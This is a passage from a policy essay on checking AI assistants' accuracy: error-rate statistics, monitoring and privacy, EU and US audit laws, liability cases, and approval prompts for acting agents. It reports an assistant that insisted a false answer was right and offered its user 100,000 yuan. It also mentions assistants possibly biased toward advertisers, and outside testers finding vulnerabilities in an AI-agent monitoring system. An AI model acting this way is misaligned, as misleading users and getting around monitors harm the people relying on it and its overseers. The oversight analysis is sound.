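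Practice without the assistant is meant to protect the skill itself. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, argue that doctors who use AI may be reallocating their skills, giving less attention to what the machine does well and more to other parts of the examination. They think this is safe only if the institution preserves the abilities doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading. They recommend scheduling periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or simulation, and separately auditing how well doctors perform with and without it.

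The separate audits matter because good results with the assistant can hide a decline in the person's own skill. But they would need a lot of data. If the pharmacist answered five questions a week unaided, and her accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, the service would need about 245 answers from before the fall and another 245 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Collecting each set would take her nearly a year. Ten pharmacists together could collect each set in five weeks, but their pooled answers would show only whether the group was getting worse, not which of them was.

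No one has established how much practice is enough. Switching the assistant off in routine work could harm patients if the assistant improves the answers they get. Practicing on old cases with known outcomes avoids that risk, and the pharmacist can learn immediately whether she was right.

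## Dividing the checking among users, deployers, developers and auditors

Each check should go to whoever can see the kind of failure it looks for and act on it. A pharmacist who reviews an assistant's replies may catch a wrong dose, but she sees only her own health service's patients. She can't tell whether the assistant favours one manufacturer's painkillers across the country, or whether last week's update made it worse on questions she never receives.

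| Failure | Who is best placed to detect it | What they have that others lack |
|---|---|---|
| A single wrong answer | The user, or a professional she asks | The facts of her own case, and a chance to check before she acts |
| A raised error rate | The deployer for its own service, the developer for everyone | Thousands of answers to similar questions |
| A bias towards the developer or an advertiser | An outside auditor who can inspect internal records | No share in the profits, and a view of payments and training goals |
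| A change after an update | The developer before release, the deployer afterwards | Access to both versions, and a set of questions to put to each |

The user is best placed to catch a single wrong answer. A user asking about a tablet, for example, is the only one who knows that she has kidney disease and the only one there when she decides whether to swallow it. But the experiments with planted errors showed that being best placed to catch errors doesn't make users good at it.

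### Why users can't measure error rates

Suppose an assistant used to get 2% of questions about medicines wrong, and a user wonders whether the rate has risen to 4%. Assume that her checks catch every error. She wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 2%, and an 80% chance of noticing if it has doubled. The number of answers she has to check is roughly:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390

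The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. In 390 answers, she should expect about eight errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If she found 13 or more, she would conclude that the assistant had got worse.

A user who asks ten questions a day and checks every answer needs 39 days. If she stops after ten days, chance could easily mislead her. In 100 answers, the 2% assistant has about a 14% chance of making four or more errors, and the 4% assistant has about a 23% chance of making two or fewer. Few people ask ten medical questions a day. At one a week, she would need seven and a half years, and the developer would have replaced the model long before she finished.

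A pharmacy chain whose assistant answers 5,000 questions a day can sample 390 answers from the previous day's log. If each takes three minutes to check, five pharmacists can check them all in a morning.

### What each way of monitoring can see

A random sample like this is the most dependable way to estimate an error rate, because an error's chance of being included doesn't depend on whether anyone has complained about it. It works less well for small groups. If 5% of the questions come from people with kidney disease, a sample of 390 answers will include only about 20 of theirs. To detect the same doubling in that group, the chain would have to read 7,800 answers or deliberately pick 390 from the group. A random sample will also probably miss very rare errors. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 390 has about a 4% chance of including one.

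Automated monitoring can search for rare errors because software can read every answer. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, ten of them dangerous, and a monitoring program flags 80% of the dangerous answers and 1% of the rest. Reviewers then have about 1,008 flagged answers to read each day, eight of them dangerous. If they instead read 1,008 randomly chosen answers a day, they would find a dangerous one about once in ten days. But the program finds only what its designers built it to recognise, and if it runs on a model similar to the assistant's, it may make the same mistakes. A developer should also have people read some of the answers that the program did not flag.

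Users can report what happened after they relied on an answer, which neither method captures. The traveller whose refund never arrives knows that the answer was wrong. Reports can't provide an error rate, though, because most errors go unreported. Suppose a million answers contain 10,000 errors, users notice a tenth of those, and one in 20 of the people who notice sends a report, so the developer receives 50 reports. If the errors double and people behave as before, it receives 100, so a jump in reports is a useful warning. A fall in reports is harder to interpret, since the errors may only have become less obvious.

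Users can sometimes find a pattern together. In 2020 Twitter introduced a tool that automatically cropped photographs, and users soon noticed that it favoured white faces over Black ones, which the company later confirmed. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists this case among audits that followed journalism or public outcry. Twitter's users could compare results because the crops were public. Conversations with an assistant are private, so 1,000 people can receive the same wrong answer without knowing about one another.

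Formal incident reporting requires companies to tell an authority when something has gone badly wrong. The authority can then connect cases that look unrelated to each company, but reporting depends on somebody linking the harm to the assistant's answer. If a woman's kidneys fail three months after she started taking a painkiller every day, her doctor may never ask where she got the advice.

Independent evaluators write their own questions and put them to several assistants, as Which? and the European Broadcasting Union did. They can publish a comparison that no developer would commission, but they don't see what real users ask. Evaluators who test unreleased models for the developers see more, though developers usually limit their time, technical information and access to the model.

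Deployers and developers need fewer answers to detect a change after an update if they put the same questions to both versions. Suppose a chain keeps 1,000 questions with known answers. The old version gets 20 wrong and the new one 40, including ten that both get wrong. The new version alone therefore gets 30 wrong, and the old version alone gets ten wrong. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least this unfavourable to the new one would happen only about once in 1,000 times. The chain can make this comparison only if it knows about the update, so developers should announce updates and keep the old version available long enough for deployers to test both.

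A bias can also be hard to detect from outside, even if the company is open about it. The same committee analysis describes the booking system that American Airlines built in the 1960s and extended to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the system always listed American's flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that this preference was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system in the first place". An auditor could compare that list with the fares. An assistant's hotel recommendations are harder to check, because the assistant may word them differently each time and mention only two of 40 candidates.

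### Post-market monitoring in the EU

The EU's AI Act combines several of these methods for high-risk systems. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, following a written plan. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell the provider about risks they find. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Article 15 requires the system's instructions to state its level of accuracy and how the provider measured it.

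These rules are close to what the checking rule needs, since they would give users and deployers an error rate and make someone responsible for keeping it up to date. But like Article 14, they apply only to high-risk systems, and not before December 2027. People who consult a general assistant at home, who have the least professional help, will also have the least information about error rates.

### The privacy cost of monitoring

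To find errors, people or software have to read conversations. Removing names doesn't always protect users, because they often include enough other detail to identify themselves. Stored conversations can also reach people neither the user nor the developer intended. In November 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to newspapers and other copyright holders that were suing the company.

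Monitoring can make answers worse. If the woman with kidney disease knows a stranger may read her question, she may leave out her diagnosis, and the assistant will give advice meant for someone with healthy kidneys.

Developers limit the loss of privacy by sampling few conversations, removing names and account details, restricting who may read them, and deleting them after a fixed period. Anthropic described a more elaborate method called Clio in 2024. A model extracts the topic and other features of each conversation, and software groups similar conversations. A model then describes each group, leaving out private details. The system discards any group whose conversations come from too few people, and analysts see only the descriptions of the rest.

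This protects users fairly well, but it also removes most of the information needed to check accuracy. An analyst could learn that many people ask about painkillers and blood pressure tablets, and perhaps that many of them seem frustrated, but not that the assistant gave a particular person the wrong dose. To find that out, a pharmacist has to read the question and the answer. She doesn't need the rest of the conversation or the user's name, so a developer could show her only the relevant exchange. Developers could also ask users for permission, though people who agree may ask different questions from people who refuse. A developer might sensibly use descriptions of groups to find where problems are likely, then have people read a small sample from those groups.

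### What the laws and pledges of 2026 cover

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that assistants run on. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require changes to a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

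Most of the demanding duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to the most advanced capabilities and to harm that can spread widely. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest of these to everyday answers, but it covers attempts to distort what large populations or powerful people believe and do. An answer that favours one hotel would hardly count. The Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions public health, so the Commission could perhaps argue that a model giving dangerous medical advice to millions of people meets it, but these rules set no maximum error rate for ordinary answers.

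In July 2026, Illinois passed the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these audits from 2028 for companies that train the largest models and have over $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

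Suppose an update leads an assistant to tell people with kidney disease that a painkiller is safe for them, and 200 of them are hospitalized over the following month. The developer would not have to report these cases under the Act, because the model did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or escape anyone's control. Anyone can submit a report to the state, but the form is for critical safety incidents, which the Act defines almost as narrowly. A developer must also publish each model's intended uses, but it could list health information among them without stating how often the model gets health questions wrong.

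The audits check whether a company has complied with the Act, including by following the safety framework it wrote for itself. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that auditors will be comparing companies with their own standards. It adds that New York's legislature had passed a similar audit rule, which was dropped during months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation because the law, on its face, doesn't let the state judge which models or outputs are good or bad.

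SB 315 is stronger on auditors' independence. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, payment can't depend on the result, and the company must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs. The company has to publish the report, though it can remove trade secrets, and it can stop auditors from taking notes or carrying documents away. It also still chooses its own auditor every year. A patient who followed a wrong answer could not sue under the law because, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

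California took a different approach in September 2026 by regulating auditors before it required audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the law, which requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that date, nobody may sell a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors can't assess their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and they must state what they were unable to examine. That last duty would help users, because a clean report means little if the auditor never saw the payment records.

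A covered audit, however, assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor has no duty to check the accuracy of medical answers unless a California law requires developers to control it. A companion law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to begin designating, by January 2028, "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the Assembly committee, a June draft would have had a commission write standards for efficacy and reliability as well as safety. The official summary of the final law mentions assessing risks and identifying metrics, so whether anyone will measure ordinary accuracy depends on how the state and its working groups interpret that wording.

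MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law and the two Californian ones but would prefer a national system. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require outside audits of the most advanced developers and override state laws on the same subject, but it has not moved forward. A software trade group objects that California is building an auditing regime before the standards it needs exist. The objection has some force for catastrophic risks, which are hard to measure, but much less for drug interactions, because pharmacists can already check answers against reference works.

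In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Amodei's commitment was part of a proposal to control how fast the most powerful models develop. Three months earlier, he had asked for compulsory testing in four areas, which the Californian committee lists as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

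Outside reviews so far have had a similar focus. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage and automated research. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor would need this kind of access to test whether advertising influences answers. An evaluator already working inside a company could run that test too if the agreement allowed it, which would probably take less effort than negotiating separate access.

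As written, the new American laws and the developers' pledges address severe risks, and the European rules on general-purpose models mostly do too. That is a reasonable priority for laws meant to prevent mass deaths, but it leaves a gap in third-party governance, one of the three levels of evidence that Manzini and colleagues want. An assistant can pass all of these checks and still get one drug question in ten wrong.

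Consumer law fills part of the gap. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when a test had found it 53% accurate on ordinary writing. The order forbids such claims without evidence. A regulator could use the same principle against a developer that exaggerated its assistant's accuracy, but not against one that published no figure. Italy's competition authority investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly enough that its assistant could invent information. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised more prominent warnings. In experiments, this kind of disclosure has done little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

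### Who pays for a false answer

The best-known ruling concerns a traveller much like the one with the $250 ticket. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for one within 90 days of buying his ticket. Air Canada refused to pay because it didn't give the discount after travel, a rule that appeared on another page of the site. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

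Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal also held that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another. This puts the duty to check on the deployer, which wrote the fare rules and could compare the chatbot's answers with them far more easily than a grieving customer could. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts.

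A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, rules out a defence like Air Canada's. A business that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to the privacy group EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.

Users of general assistants have had less success. In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China rejected a claim by a man whose assistant had given him false information about a university campus. When he objected, the assistant insisted it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The court held that the assistant couldn't make promises on the company's behalf, and that the company was liable only if it was at fault. The company had warned users about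 errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them, and the man hadn't proved any loss.

The difference from Moffatt's case is understandable, because an airline's chatbot gives information about the airline's own rules, while a developer can't check every fact about every university. But a fault standard gives developers a reason to measure their error rates only if courts ask what steps would have been reasonable. A developer that knew its assistant got a tenth of kidney-disease questions wrong, and did nothing, should find it harder to defend itself. A developer that never measured the rate might then be better off, unless courts treat the failure to measure as a fault in itself.

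Warnings have helped developers in the United States too. In May 2025 a court in Georgia dismissed a defamation claim by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist didn't believe it, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's notices that ChatGPT could be wrong. A court in Hamburg took a stricter view in September 2025, when it provisionally ordered xAI to stop its assistant Grok from repeating a false claim about a campaign group's funding. Both cases concerned harm to the subject of an answer, so they don't settle what a developer owes to a user who acts on one.

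Courts expect professionals to check AI answers themselves. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered two cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that didn't exist. In one, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 citations were to invented cases. The court said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and warned of penalties as severe as prosecution. Lawyers have access to law reports and a duty to the court, so the ruling doesn't show how much checking laypeople should have to do.

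The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a person injured by defective software doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. But the directive excludes mere information from the definition of a product. Courts will have to decide whether a wrong dose from an assistant is a fault in the software or just false information. The traveller couldn't recover his $200 under the directive in either case, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

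Even clear liability gives companies a weak incentive to prevent errors when each customer's loss is small. Suppose an airline's assistant gives 10,000 wrong refund answers that each cost a customer $200, for a total loss of $2 million. If one customer in 50 makes a claim and wins, the airline pays $40,000, so it would save money by ignoring any improvement that cost more. Someone who can count all 10,000 errors therefore still needs to monitor the assistant, and a regulator or a group action needs to be able to make the airline pay for them.

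### When the assistant acts as well as answers

Assistants can increasingly do what they used to recommend. The traveller might ask one to cancel his ticket and buy the cheaper one, and the timing of the check then becomes important. Under the checking rule, a check was worth p × d × L, the chance of an error times the chance of catching it times the loss. If he checks only after the assistant has acted, the value is:

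p × d × r × L

where r is the share of the loss that he can still recover. When the assistant was wrong 5% of the time, reading the fare conditions before the cancellation was worth $8. If the rail company would refund half of his loss afterwards, a late check is worth $4, and if it refunds nothing, a late check is worth nothing. An assistant that only answers leaves a gap between the advice and the act in which he can check. One that acts closes the gap unless its designer puts a pause there.

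Assistants usually pause by asking the user for approval, which works if requests are rare. Suppose an assistant that manages someone's email, calendar and shopping asks for permission 40 times a day, and one request in 400 would cause harm. The user would see a harmful request about every ten days, after approving almost 400 harmless ones. Like the pharmacist reviewing accurate replies, the user has to watch for rare errors, but isn't paid to do it.

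Figures from Anthropic suggest that approval becomes routine. The company reported in 2026 that users of its programming assistant, Claude Code, approved 93% of requests. Users may have been careless, or most requests may have deserved approval. Anthropic also found that new users let the assistant act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Some experienced users may have learned when this was safe, while others may have grown tired of clicking.

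A developer can keep requests informative by having the assistant make fewer of them. If the shopping assistant asks only before it spends money, deletes something or writes to a stranger, it might make four requests a day, which might cover 80% of the harmful actions. One request in 50 would then be harmful instead of one in 400. The other 20% of harmful actions would happen without a request, about once in 50 days, so they must be actions that she can undo or that can't do her much harm. Spending limits, a delay before a payment becomes final and a separate computing environment in which the assistant can't reach important files help to ensure this. Anthropic found that confining Claude Code to such an environment cut requests by 84% in internal use.

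The wording of the approval request also matters. If the assistant describes its own action, the traveller is relying on one more answer that may be wrong. An assistant that has misread the fare conditions will ask whether it may "cancel your refundable ticket", and approving that request won't protect the traveller. The booking system should supply the details instead: the ticket to be cancelled, the refund amount (which may be zero) and the price of the new ticket.
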